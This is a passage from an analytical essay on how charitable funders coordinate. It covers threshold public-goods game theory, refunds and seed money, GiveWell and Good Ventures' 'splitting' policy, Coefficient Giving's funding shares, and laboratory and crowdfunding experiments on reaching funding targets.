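Adding D makes the project easier to start, because the tipping point was higher, at 53%, with only three funders. But three funders who were confident in one another would all pay, so the project was certain to be funded. When four funders are equally confident, each sometimes holds back and relies on the others, and the project fails about 7% of the time. About 60% of the time all four pay, and the fourth million adds nothing. If they share values, they average about 19 units, compared with 20 if they had ignored the project and 23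 if they had agreed which three should pay.

Nöldeke and Peña proved that even in the best equilibrium of this type, each additional possible contributor lowers both the chance of success and everyone's expected payoff. In one of their examples, a project needs six contributors and is worth five times what contributing costs. Groups of up to 22 can sustain contributions, but in a larger group nobody contributes. Nöldeke and Peña see this as support for the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that larger groups do less to further their common interests.

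The result assumes that people have no way of sorting out roles. Nöldeke and Peña point out that this assumption fails when a group meets repeatedly and its members can respond to what the others did before. A few foundations that fund the same field every year are much more like such a group than like 22 strangers, so it's worthwhile for them to agree on who will stay out.

### Refunds

In the examples so far, funders lose any money they pay into a failed project. They could use an assurance contract, under which the project collects pledges only if the total reaches the target. This helps with both traps. Pledging to the 18-unit project can't do any harm, because if pledges fall short, all three funders take their outside options, for a total of 15. With the 12-unit project, one funder's refusal now releases all three funders' money, so everyone pledging is no longer an equilibrium.

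Partial refunds help in the same way, but less. If funders can recover half of what they put into a failed project, the required confidence in each partner falls from 53% to 49% for the 18-unit project and rises from 65% to 75% for the 12-unit one.

Full refunds don't get rid of the equilibrium in which nobody pledges to the 18-unit project. If the others stay out, one pledge makes no difference, so a funder gains nothing by making it. Refunds even add an equilibrium in which one funder pledges and the other two don't. A second pledge would still leave the project short, and the lone pledger, who would be refunded, gains nothing by withdrawing. Palfrey and Rosenthal found that, in general, every equilibrium with definite choices survives when refunds are introduced, and new ones may appear. When people contribute with some probability, though, each equilibrium without refunds has a counterpart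 with refunds in which the expected number of contributors is higher.

Suppose a project costs $1 million and two funders each value it at $600,000. If neither pledges anything, neither can do better by changing their pledge, because completing the project alone would cost $1 million. Pledging nothing is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the project is worth $200,000 more to them than it costs. *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989) gives reasons to think such bad equilibria are implausible, using a model in which people can pledge any amount and everybody knows what the project is worth to everybody else.

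But no sensible funder would pledge more than $600,000, since a smaller pledge is always at least as good and sometimes better. If each funder knows this about the other, each knows that a pledge below $400,000 could never complete the project. So both should pledge more than $400,000. That leaves a gap of less than $600,000, which either funder would rather fill than let the project fail. Bagnoli and Lipman proved that, for any number of people, this sort of reasoning leaves only equilibria in which a worthwhile project gets exactly the money it needs and nobody pays more than the project is worth to them.

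The proof doesn't determine how the funders split the cost. In the example, any split of the $1 million in which each funder pays between $400,000 and $600,000 is an equilibrium. Two funders who both hold out for the smaller share could still fail to agree.

The result also depends on the project being all or nothing. In Bagnoli and Lipman's example, two neighbors each value a first streetlight at $1,000 and a second at $700. One light costs $1,000 and two cost $2,300. They should buy both, because the second is worth $1,400 to them together and adds $1,300 to the cost. But if they raise $2,300 at once, one of them must pay more than $1,000. That person could pay $1,000 less, still have the first light, and lose only $700 of benefit. An organization like Lightcone, which can use money beyond what it needs to survive, may have the same problem, because a donor can trim a gift without forcing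 it to close. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one light at a time and stop as soon as a round falls short.

Their most demanding assumption is that everybody knows everybody else's valuation. They say that the result should survive a little uncertainty about this, but that more could leave projects short of money, because people weigh a smaller pledge against a lower chance of success. Uncertainty about the cost can be worse. *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that when contributors don't know the cost in advance, there is often no equilibrium that provides enough. Some patterns of uncertainty cause this however small the uncertainty is, and enough uncertainty always causes it. The case for assurance contracts therefore rests partly on the charity having a firm budget.

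### Paying first

Funders can also avoid the equilibrium in which nobody gives by giving in turn. In Andreoni's model, large early gifts, known as seed money, can remove that equilibrium because they reduce the amount left to raise.

The effect of seed money depends on its size. If A has publicly paid its $1 million toward the 18-unit project, B and C are still in a stag hunt, but each now depends on only one other funder. B needs to be at least 28% sure that C will pay, down from 53% sure that both A and C will. If the first $2 million is in place, B should complete the project by itself, so the outcome in which nobody else pays is no longer stable.

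Seed money can therefore start a good project that no funder would risk starting alone, but it can just as easily draw funders into the 12-unit project, which should not be funded. A conditional pledge avoids this because the lead donor can still put its money into its outside option if the others decline.

Going first can also let a donor avoid paying. Varian (1990), in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, studied two people giving to something where each extra dollar does some good, rather than an all-or-nothing project. Suppose, in his main example, that one donor would give $1 million if acting alone and a less enthusiastic one would give $500,000. If they decide at the same time, the keener donor gives $1 million and the other gives nothing. But if the keener donor goes first, it can publicly give nothing and leave the other to give $500,000, so the cause gets half as much. The keener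 donor prefers this whenever the other would give more than about 37% of what the keener donor would give alone.

If the less enthusiastic donor goes first, it gives nothing and the other pays the full $1 million. Varian showed that if the two bid for the right to go first, the less enthusiastic one will bid more, because it can free-ride on the more generous partner. He also proved that, for a wider range of preferences, giving in sequence never raises more than giving at the same time.

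This is consistent with the case for seed money because the two models are about different kinds of project. When the 18-unit project needs all three funders, a refusal ends it. If D is available, the first of the four to refuse saves its money, but the other three still have reason to pay and the project is just as large. In Varian's model, moving first changes who pays and also shrinks the project.

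There is some evidence that people exploit the first move less than they could. Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, tested Varian's model with pairs of people. In one setting, pairs gave less in total when they gave in turn than when they gave at the same time, as the model predicts, but those who went first didn't get the predicted advantage.

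Varian also found a remedy, in which each donor first names a rate at which it will subsidize the other's gifts, and then both decide how much to give. The only equilibrium is then the efficient one. In the example above, the two would raise $1.5 million, and the keener donor would pay two thirds of every dollar, whichever donor formally gave it. The scheme resembles a matching pledge, in which a donor promises to add a set amount for each dollar that others give, up to a limit, except that here both donors make the promise.

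### Paying in instalments

Funders often pay for a long project in stages. In *Joint Projects without Commitment*, Admati and Perry (1991) modeled two partners who take turns adding money toward a project, with no refunds. They proved that the partners may never complete the project, even if it is worth more to them than it costs. If the partners instead promise amounts that fall due only once the promises cover the whole cost, the outcome is efficient.

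Paying in instalments is risky partly because money already spent gives a funder no leverage over its partner. Suppose A has paid for the first stage. A still wants the finished project as much as before, and finishing it now costs less, so the partner may wait to see whether A will pay for the second stage too. If A expects this, it has less reason to pay for the first.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews reached a more hopeful result in 2000. In their model, everybody can give money over many rounds but sees only the running total. If the contributors are patient, want similar things and have enough rounds, there are equilibria in which they finish the project or come very close. Each person gives a little at a time and stops if the total falls behind, so nobody risks much at once, and anyone who holds back may cause the others to stop giving.

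So instalments can make cooperation harder or easier. They are most promising when funders can make small payments, check progress often and credibly threaten to stop. A project that needs two or three large payments is closer to Admati and Perry's case, and there it seems safer to get conditional commitments for the whole budget before anyone pays.

### Which outcome to expect

A's Shapley value for the 18-unit project is 6 units whether A is sure that its partners will pay or sure that they won't. If A compares this share with its outside option of 5, it will therefore pay in both cases and waste its money in the second. Treating the decision as a game avoids this mistake because A has to state what it expects B and C to do before deciding. It also shows how refunds or public announcements can get a project funded that would otherwise fail, without changing anyone's share of the 18 units.

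But the game has two equilibria, one in which all three funders pay and one in which none do. Everyone does best if all three pay, but staying out is safer because a funder that does so is certain to get something for its million. Rational funders who know that the others are rational could end up in either equilibrium.

It doesn't help to assume that a funder knows nothing about its partners. If that means each is 50% likely to pay, the chance that both pay is 25%. This is just below the required 28%, so A should stay out. If it means that zero, one and two partners paying are equally likely, the chance is 33% and A should pay. Neither seems a more natural way of describing ignorance than the other. (Both say to stay out of the 12-unit project.)

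The choice is harder when several good projects need money. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, point out that donors then risk supporting different projects as well as giving too little. Suppose there are two identical 18-unit projects. A is certain that B and C will each contribute to one of them, but has no idea which. The chance that both choose the same project as A is only 25%, so A should spend its money elsewhere. If B and C reason the same way, neither project happens, although all three funders were willing to contribute to either.

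One solution is to let donors give their money to an intermediary that chooses which project to fund. In laboratory games run by Corazzini and colleagues, this option made success more likely, but only when the rules required the intermediary to pass on everything it received. When it could keep the money, donors gave less than they did with no intermediary.

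## Sharing a gap that one large funder could fill

Sometimes one funder could pay for a whole project alone, but every funder would rather someone else paid. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, called this the "giver's dilemma". In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), Alice and Bob are each willing to fill the same charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can give their own money to something else. Each therefore has a reason to keep quiet about their plans and wait.

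Suppose the gap is $1 million and Alice and Bob have $1 million each. Each values filling the gap at 10 units, their own second choice at 5, and the other's second choice at 1.

| What happens | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice fills the gap | 11 | 15 |
| Bob fills the gap | 15 | 11 |
| Each pays half | 13 | 13 |
| Both pay in full, and the extra million is wasted | 10 | 10 |
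| Neither pays | 6 | 6 |

When one funder could fill the gap alone, a funder who expects the other to pay wants to stay out, whereas the same expectation was a reason to pay when a project needed several funders. If the two can't talk and neither has a reason to go first, the equilibrium is for each to pay with a probability of one half. A quarter of the time nobody fills the gap, and a quarter of the time both pay to fill it. Each funder averages 10.5 units, which is less than the 11 Alice would get by announcing that she will pay for everything.

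Karnofsky's ideal was for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. The total value is 26 units whether they split the cost or one of them pays it all, but with an even split neither loses by telling the truth. Michelle Hutchinson, a reader, suggested that donors with similar values could do better still by pooling what they know, so that one fills the gap and the other funds the best remaining project they can find.

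### A donor who told GiveWell too much

GiveWell faced a real case of this in December 2014. It thought the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a deworming charity, could make good use of up to $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million relied on the same analysis but had slightly different values and put the maximum at $8.3 million. The donor told GiveWell about the gift in advance.

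Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, was giving SCI $3 million. GiveWell expected that this grant, the donor's $1 million and money from other sources would bring SCI to about $6.3 million with little or no help from anybody else. If GiveWell had acted on this expectation, it would have steered its other donors elsewhere, and SCI would have ended up with $6.3 million. If the donor had said nothing until the end of the season, GiveWell would have steered another $1 million to SCI, for a total of $7.3 million. The donor's honesty could therefore have cost SCI $1 million.

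GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between the two outcomes. It thought that ignoring what it knew would be unfair to its other readers, while making full use of it would antagonize the donor and discourage people from sharing their plans. The donor accepted this as a good-faith compromise. But because the donor had been honest, only half of the donor's million was extra money for SCI.

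David Barry, another reader, tried averaging the two preferred maximums, weighted by the money on each side. With $3.3 million on GiveWell's side and $1 million on the donor's, the target would be $6.77 million, almost the same as GiveWell's. But a donor could gain by exaggerating under this formula. A donor who named a maximum of $25 million could raise the target by $4.35 million with a gift of $1 million. GiveWell's midpoint is safer because it depends on what the donor could have achieved by staying silent. That is at most $1 million more for SCI, whatever maximum the donor names.

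Sempere later suggested using Shapley values, which for two parties means dividing the gains from cooperation equally. Suppose the donor's million does 1 unit of good with GiveWell's research and would have done 0.4 without it. The gain is 0.6 units, so the donor gets credit for 0.7 units and GiveWell for 0.3. A donor who would have found SCI anyway gets credit for the full unit.

Unlike the midpoint, Sempere's rule distinguishes between these two donors, which is a point in its favor. But to use it, GiveWell would have to know what the donor would have done without its research, where any displaced money would go, and how much each side valued the results. The donor could overstate what they would have done otherwise, and nobody could check. Sempere also noted that the two sides' values may not be measurable on the same scale. For a decision in the middle of the giving season, the midpoint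 was more practical.

### Good Ventures pays half

GiveWell can talk to one donor with a million dollars but not to thousands of small donors. In 2014 Good Ventures expected to give a little more than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. It could have waited until they had given and then topped up every charity to its target, but each individual's gift would then only have reduced what Good Ventures gave. To avoid this, Good Ventures announced its grants before the giving season began. GiveWell also decided not to publish running totals, and to tell donors only when a charity was sure to reach its maximum.

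More money was at stake the next year. According to GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Good Ventures could have given the top charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. If Good Ventures had filled all their funding gaps, GiveWell would have stopped recommending them to individual donors. GiveWell expected those donors to give tens of millions of dollars that year and much more in the long run.

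GiveWell therefore recommended splitting, a policy under which a funder pays a fixed share of a gap and leaves the rest to others, regardless of what they do. It made an exception for the most valuable gaps, which totaled $24.9 million and which it wanted Good Ventures to fill completely. Good Ventures was to give either that amount or half the total of all the gaps that looked much better than cash transfers and would suit individual donors, whichever was larger. Half the total was larger, at about $44.4 million, which implies that the gaps totaled about $89 million. Good Ventures spent the money on the gaps in order of priority instead of paying half of each.

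GiveWell had no precise argument for 50%. It chose the figure largely because it didn't want to base the share, or seem to base it, on predictions of what individuals would give. Otherwise, Good Ventures would have given less when individuals were expected to give more, which is the problem splitting was meant to solve.

Splitting works less well if unfilled gaps carry over to the next year. Suppose a charity's needs persist and the large funder pays half of whatever is left each year. A $100 gift now makes next year's gap $100 smaller, so the large funder gives $50 less that year, $25 less in the second year and $12.50 less in the third. By then the charity is only $12.50 better off. The gift does more if some needs lapse when nobody pays for them. If a quarter of them lapse each year, $100 meets about $40 of needs that would otherwise have gone unmet. In 2014, GiveWell accepted that gifts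 in one year might reduce Good Ventures' grants in the next, but it considered the link weak because circumstances changed so much.

### Other rules for a large funder

In May 2016 Karnofsky discussed the problem with Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University. Ali hadn't heard of splitting but thought it defensible, and he knew of no research on exactly this problem, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016). The table shows how four rules would work for a $10 million gap if other donors gave $2 million.

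| Large funder's rule | Large funder gives | Charity receives | One more outside dollar adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever gap remains | $8 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| Match other gifts | $2 million | $4 million | $2 |
| Pay half the gap | $5 million | $7 million | $1 |
| Pay half, then half of what remains | $6.5 million | $8.5 million | 50 cents |

Filling every remaining gap looks best for the charity if other donors keep giving, as the table assumes. Ali thought they might keep giving for a couple of years, then stop once they realized their gifts made no difference. People in economic experiments also take time to adjust to new incentives.

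Matching gives other donors the strongest incentive to give, and some AI safety funders now use matching pledges. But if Good Ventures had matched donations, individual donors would have decided how much it gave and to which charities. Economists also hadn't settled whether people respond to a match by halving what they would otherwise have given.

With splitting, the large funder moves first, so the other donors know how much is left to raise. Ali saw this as an advantage over a game in which all the donors have to guess at the same time. GiveWell could also have announced a target for individuals without revealing Good Ventures' share, but it considered this incompatible with its commitment to transparency.

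Ali also described the 1/n rule, under which each of n people who can't communicate takes on an equal share of the problem. If everybody follows the rule, the group raises exactly what it needs. The rule works less well when the funders are very unequal. A foundation and 9,999 individuals would have to pay $1,000 each toward a $10 million gap, which is trivial for the foundation and too much for many of the individuals. A foundation that pays half is in effect using the same rule but counting all the individuals as one funder.

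The mixed rule combines splitting with filling the remaining gap. In the example, the large funder first gives $5 million and waits. Others give $2 million, which leaves a $3 million gap, and the large funder then pays half of it, $1.5 million. The charity receives $8.5 million. If others had given one dollar more, the large funder would have paid 50 cents less, so the charity would have gained only 50 cents.

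Under the mixed rule, if the gap is G and others give x, up to half of G, the charity receives 3G/4 + x/2. If the gap is $10 million, the charity gets $7.5 million even if every other donor leaves. That is more than the $7 million it gets from plain splitting when others give $2 million. But if others would give $4 million under plain splitting, the mixed rule raises less whenever it causes them to give less than $3 million. The mixed rule also costs the large funder more.

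GiveWell considered another version, in which the large funder ensures that at least 80% of the gap is filled. This would be worse for incentives when outside giving is low. In the example, the large funder would add $1 million to bring the total to $8 million. Further outside gifts would only reduce that top-up until others had given $3 million. After that, each dollar they gave would add a full dollar to the total.

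### Why Good Ventures stopped splitting

Splitting determined the size of Good Ventures' grants to the top charities for only one year, partly because it left open what Good Ventures should do with the money it kept. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, called this the "last dollar" question, meaning the last money Good Ventures would eventually give away. In 2015 the benchmark for that dollar had been cash transfers to very poor people, though GiveWell had warned that this might be too low.

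By December 2016, Karnofsky tentatively guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities now. One rough calculation was based on four possible developments, such as finding billions of dollars' worth of good projects to reduce risks from advanced AI, each with an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as the top charities. The chance that at least one would happen was 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Even if the saved money did no good in the other 66% of cases, it would on average do about 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 times as much good as giving it to the top charities now.

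Taken alone, this was a reason to give the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky still recommended $50 million, similar to the year before, because it seemed unwise to make a large cut based on a guess that might soon change. Some support for well-established ways of helping the poor also seemed worthwhile in itself. Karnofsky continued to favor splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems, but regretted spending nearly all the time set aside for this decision on coordination instead of the value of the last dollar.

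Under the new view, w was now greater than v in the displacement formula, so a small donor did more good by freeing a dollar for Good Ventures to spend later than by adding one to a top charity. Only donors who shared Karnofsky's view of the alternatives would welcome this. A donor who gave to SCI to treat children for worms might not want to free up money for AI research.

### Hoffman's objections

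Critics thought the policy was wrong from the start. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman argued that if Good Ventures' last dollar would do more good than a dollar given to the top charities, it was unclear why Good Ventures funded them at all, and that otherwise it should fund them fully. Funding them partially implied both that Good Ventures thought these charities were among its best options and that it lacked the money to cover them. Hoffman thought it very unlikely that both were true. He didn't accuse anyone of intending to deceive donors, but he wanted GiveWell and Good Ventures to offer refunds to those who felt misled.

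Hoffman also objected to treating other donors as opponents in a negotiation. They hadn't begun withholding money because of Good Ventures, so he saw no reason for Good Ventures to start. And if it did want to pay only its fair share, its size suggested a share of more than 80%, not 50%.

Karnofsky replied that splitting was meant to approximate what a friendly discussion with all the donors would have produced. Individual giving was likely to grow, so a share based on its current level would be a poor guide, and 50% was a plausible long-run figure. Karnofsky also denied that the policy was misleading, since GiveWell had explained it openly. Most GiveWell donors didn't base their gifts on the opinions of the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), and many had never heard of it.

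A commenter raised a different problem, that the charity would get too much money if Good Ventures filled a gap and other donors also gave. Two donors with the same favorite charity but different second choices would cooperate by sharing its costs. Hoffman answered that donors could keep each other informed, and Good Ventures could start with a partial grant and fill gaps as they appeared. This would prevent waste but restore the problem GiveWell was trying to avoid, because anyone who understood the plan would see that their gift only saved Good Ventures money.

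The disagreement depends a good deal on how many donors would leave and where their money would go. Karnofsky thought that in 2015 full funding would have put Good Ventures' dollars to slightly better use but other donors' dollars to worse use. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good at a top charity, 0.9 as the last dollar Good Ventures spends, and 0.3 wherever discouraged donors would send it. An extra dollar from Good Ventures then gains 0.1 units, but each outside dollar it drives away loses 0.7. Full funding is better only if each extra dollar drives away less than about 14 cents. If GiveWell could redirect the discouraged donors to its next-best charities, worth 0.8 units per dollar, that threshold would rise to 50 cents.

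Those numbers are invented, and GiveWell could only guess at the real ones. Michael Dickens had suggested in a comment on the 2015 policy that Good Ventures could fill one charity's gap and match donations to another, to see how donors responded. The test would have been imperfect, but it was probably worth trying with tens of millions of dollars at stake each year. Hoffman was right that GiveWell hadn't shown that 50% was the best share. But limiting the choice to full funding or none, as he did, seems too strict for a funder so unsure what its last dollar was worth.

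### Limits on one funder's share of a budget

Coefficient Giving often leaves part of a grantee's budget to other funders. Melanie Basnak, one of its grantmakers, says it does this to encourage organizations to find a wider range of supporters and become more sustainable. Her team ideally covers around 50% of a grantee's budget, but often covers 70–100% for newer groups. She thinks it would be irresponsible to become the only funder, or nearly the only one, of most of the groups her team funds. Coefficient Giving assesses a grantee at its full projected budget, so a partial grant doesn't mean that the rest of the budget is poor value.

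A limit like this affects other donors differently from a fixed split. If Coefficient Giving will pay up to half of a budget, each outside dollar lets it give another dollar. With a 70% limit, each outside dollar lets it give $2.33. Coefficient Giving calls these implicit matches, and has occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to diversify their funding.

The effect lasts only while the limit is holding back the grant. Suppose an organization can use $4 million, and Coefficient Giving wants to fund it but won't provide more than half of its funding. If others have given $1 million, the total is $2 million and another outside dollar adds $2. Once others have given $2 million, the budget is full and another outside dollar displaces one from Coefficient Giving. Whether a gift will be matched therefore depends on whether the organization is still short of money.

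Even when the match is real, the matching dollar would have done some good elsewhere. If a dollar does v units of good at the organization and w at Coefficient Giving's next-best option, an outside dollar that brings in a matching dollar from Coefficient Giving adds 2v − w units.

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that it could usually recommend AI safety grants to other donors that were 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. One reason was that some grantees needed money from other sources, and some good projects didn't suit Good Ventures. Another was that independent funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. For example, it had been slow to recognize that technical safety research was becoming more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of it.

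If money could move freely between funders, a gap of 2–5 times would be hard to explain, because Good Ventures could switch to the better grants. The gap makes more sense if the best remaining projects need somebody else's money. But the estimate came from an organization trying to recruit donors. It also compared selected recommendations with Good Ventures' marginal grants, so a donor choosing without advice shouldn't expect to do as well.

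The estimate also predates a large increase in spending. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025 and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. This could make outside donors' money relatively more valuable, if Good Ventures has had to accept weaker grants at the margin, or less valuable, if it has filled gaps outsiders would have funded. The new money includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. If Coefficient Giving had insisted on paying no more than half, Resolution would have needed another $160 million from other donors to receive that grant in full.

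### Paying until the margins are equal

Coefficient Giving now tries to fund GiveWell's recommendations until GiveWell's marginal grants do as much good per dollar as its own, since otherwise it could do more good by moving money between them.

In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving expected that sum to make the two roughly equal. It committed this much partly because GiveWell had raised less from others than expected. In 2023, GiveWell's median projection was that it would raise $421 million from other sources in 2024, but it raised $307 million.

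A change in how Coefficient Giving compared the two organizations' estimates mattered more. GiveWell is more skeptical about speculative policy and research grants, so Coefficient Giving increased an adjustment factor in GiveWell's favor from 1.18 to 1.6. Coefficient Giving had also found that health benefits, which it values 25% more than GiveWell does relative to income, made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, not 50%. Together, these changes made GiveWell's grants look 44% better. GiveWell gives such comparisons less weight because estimates for speculative work depend heavily on uncertain assumptions.

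Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a much larger commitment. Coefficient Giving had halved its bar for global health grants and would now pay $100 for a year of healthy life. It put the new bar at roughly 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell had lowered its own bar from 8 to 6. On these figures, GiveWell's marginal grants were still about a third better than Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving planned to keep comparing the two and might move more money to GiveWell if the difference persisted.

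This is closer to filling whatever gap remains than to the 2015 split. When other donors give GiveWell less, its marginal grants do more good, so Coefficient Giving has a reason to give more, and vice versa. But if the margins really are equal, the displaced money does about as much good elsewhere, so a donor who shares Coefficient Giving's values loses little, while one who cares only about the programs GiveWell recommends loses more. Coefficient Giving argues that its commitment shouldn't change how donors choose between GiveWell and its other global health work.

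The $1 billion is also large compared with GiveWell's recent spending. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants for 2025 and more than $400 million in the first half of 2026, with a total for the year likely to approach or exceed $1 billion. GiveWell is expanding its research so that it can direct several times as much in future. Donors therefore have less reason to give elsewhere this year and come back when Coefficient Giving's money runs out than they would if GiveWell could spend only a fixed amount.

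Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off and wants other funders to take over. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it announced support for new funds open to several donors and said it would favor those that could absorb $100 million or more from others. It wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself. In effect, Coefficient Giving is Alice, filling the gap this year in the hope that Bob will fill a larger one later. But much of the money it expects from Bob depends on volatile assets, and it accepts that the money may never arrive. If it doesn't, the charities that expanded will need more money than before just as their largest funder cuts back.

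## Experimental and crowdfunding evidence on reaching a funding target

In theory, funders who need one another may all pay or all hold back. Economists have studied which happens by giving people small sums of money and letting them decide how much to put toward a shared target. Most participants were students playing for the price of a meal or two, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often foundations would succeed. Comparing results under different rules is more useful.

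### One project

In a typical experiment, each member of a small group receives tokens worth real money. Members can keep tokens for themselves or contribute them to benefit the whole group, which happens only if total contributions reach a threshold.

Groups often fail to reach a funding target. In experiments that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker published in 1989, people lost whatever they had contributed if the project failed. Groups succeeded 31% of the time when reaching the threshold required 44% of the group's tokens, 27% when it required 87%, and 15% when it required all of them. Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi cite these figures in *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (2014) and report a much higher success rate in their own experiment, possibly because their project was worth more.

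Croson and Marks (2000), in *Step Returns in Threshold Public Goods*, combined earlier results with new experiments and found that people contribute more when a project's "step return" is higher. The step return is the project's total value to the group divided by its funding threshold.

In the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, four students each had 55 tokens and earned two points for every token they kept. If the group contributed 132 tokens, every member received 162 points, regardless of who had contributed. If it fell short, the contributed tokens earned nothing. A student therefore ended a round with 110 points if nobody contributed, 206 if all four gave 33 tokens, and 44 after giving 33 tokens to a project that failed. By the same reasoning as for funder A, giving 33 tokens made sense if there was at least a 41% chance that the others would supply the remaining 99, which is close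 to the 42% chance that would justify paying for the 12-unit project.

Groups reached the threshold in 81% of rounds, and in 75% of first rounds, before anyone had seen how the others behaved. So strangers who cannot talk can often fund a project together if it is the only one on offer and clearly worth having. The project in this experiment had a step return of about 2.5. The 18-unit project is worth only 1.2 times what the same money would produce elsewhere, and none of the newer experiments in this section tested a return that low.

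### Several projects at once

Having more good projects to choose from can leave donors worse off. Corazzini and colleagues divided 240 students among five versions of their game, each with 12 groups that stayed together for 12 rounds. Four of the versions offered four projects, but a group could afford only one.

| Projects on offer | Success in first round | Success over 12 rounds | Average points per round |
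|---|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 81% | 189 |
| Four identical | 0% | 48% | 143 |
| Four identical, with one suggested at random | 58% | 63% | 166 |
| One good and three slightly worse | 75% | 81% | 188 |
| One good and three slightly better | 0% | 38% | 130 |

With four identical projects, the students spread their tokens across projects and gave less, an average of 28 tokens each compared with 37 in the single-project version. With experience, their success rate rose from 27% in the first four rounds to 60% in the next four, and by the last four the difference from the single-project version was no longer statistically significant.

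When one project stood out as the best, the problem disappeared. A random suggestion on the screen seemed to help, but over all 12 rounds the success rate didn't differ significantly from the rate with no suggestion or with a single project.

The last row of the table is the most worrying for funders. The "good" project in that row was identical to the one that groups funded 81% of the time when they had no alternative, and it was easy to agree on because it differed from the others. But the students tried to fund the three slightly better projects, which they couldn't tell apart, and in the first four rounds they averaged 69 points, compared with the 110 they would have had by keeping everything. Three foundations could do worse by searching separately for the best project than by settling for an obvious good one.

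Giving groups more money didn't help much. In an extra version with 48 students, each had 220 tokens, so a group could fund all four projects. Groups funded at least one project 77% of the time but all four only 24% of the time, and contributed a smaller share of their tokens than in the single-project version.

Ansink, Koetse and colleagues (2017), in *Crowdfunding public goods*, tested competing projects in a more realistic setting. They recruited 450 people, chosen to be representative of the Dutch population, and put them in groups of six. Each person had tokens worth €6.80 and could contribute through a website at any time over four days. Contributors got back whatever they had given to projects that missed their targets.

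Groups funded an average of 1.4 projects when they were shown two. When the researchers added four worse projects, groups funded only 0.9, although they contributed slightly more in total. The students in the earlier experiment had almost entirely ignored the worse options, but the Dutch participants, who spent an estimated 17 minutes on the game over four days, did not. A busy grantmaker skimming a long list of proposals may be more like the Dutch participants.

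### Letting one person choose

Donors who can't agree on a project can let somebody else pick. In their delegation games, Corazzini and colleagues offered groups of four students 12 projects. Four of the projects were better than the rest, and which four changed every four rounds. Each version had 18 groups, and the students earned about €14.50 an hour.

Groups funded a project in 39% of rounds without an intermediary and in 66% with an intermediary that had to pass on everything it received. When the intermediary could keep the money, the rate was 30%, which was not significantly different from the rate without an intermediary.

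Most of the benefit of an intermediary came when the choice of projects was new. In the three rounds that began with a fresh set of best projects, groups without an intermediary succeeded in 1 of 54 attempts, while groups whose intermediary had to pass the money on succeeded in 33 of 54. In the other rounds, the success rates were 52% and 68%, respectively. Groups without an intermediary used the first round to signal which project they preferred, then followed those signals. An intermediary is therefore most useful in a young field where opportunities keep changing, and less useful to funders who renew the same grants every year.

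People also entrusted more to the intermediary when the rule about passing money on applied, an average of 85 tokens per group compared with 48 when it didn't. Foundations have contracts and reputations to protect them from an intermediary that keeps their money, but they may still worry that it will spend the money on projects they like less. This experiment didn't test that worry, because everybody in a group benefited equally from any given project.

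### Whose favorite wins

Donors with different favorites can also coordinate by following the richest among them. Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated selection of collective action*, tested this with 240 participants, mostly students, who took part over Zoom and earned €14.42 on average. Each of the experiment's four versions had 15 groups of four, and each group played 12 rounds. The four best projects were worth the same to the group as a whole, but in two versions each member had a different favorite that paid them a little extra.

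| Differences within the group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Favorites only | 34% |
| Wealth only | 54% |
| Favorites and wealth | 57% |

Groups succeeded least often when their members had equal wealth but different favorite projects. Making their wealth unequal raised the success rate from 34% to 57%, because it gave them an obvious project to choose. When these unequal groups succeeded, they funded the richest member's favorite 96% of the time.

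In the first round, before the richest member could lead by example, the three poorer members already gave more to the richest member's favorite project than to any other, including their own favorites. The members could not talk to each other, so the richest member couldn't have persuaded them. Each poorer member seems to have expected the others to follow the richest member.

The richest members also paid the most. The next table covers the groups that had both kinds of difference and succeeded at least as often as the median group.

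| Tokens available per round | Average contribution | Share contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 62 | 82% |
| 62 | 45 | 72% |
| 48 | 25 | 53% |
| 34 | 24 | 70% |

People gave more if they were richer and if the group was funding their favorite. In the groups that succeeded most often, the richest members did not end up with significantly higher earnings than the others, even though they had started with more than twice as much as the poorest.

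Sharing costs roughly in proportion to wealth is closer to Hoffman's view of what Good Ventures owed than to GiveWell's 50%, although the wealth gap between Good Ventures and an individual donor is far larger than the gap in the experiment. The result about favorites is less reassuring. Following a favorite did no harm in the experiment because all four favorites were equally good for the group. If the largest funder in a field misjudges a project, smaller funders who follow that funder to coordinate will repeat the mistake, and the money the project raises will look like independent support.

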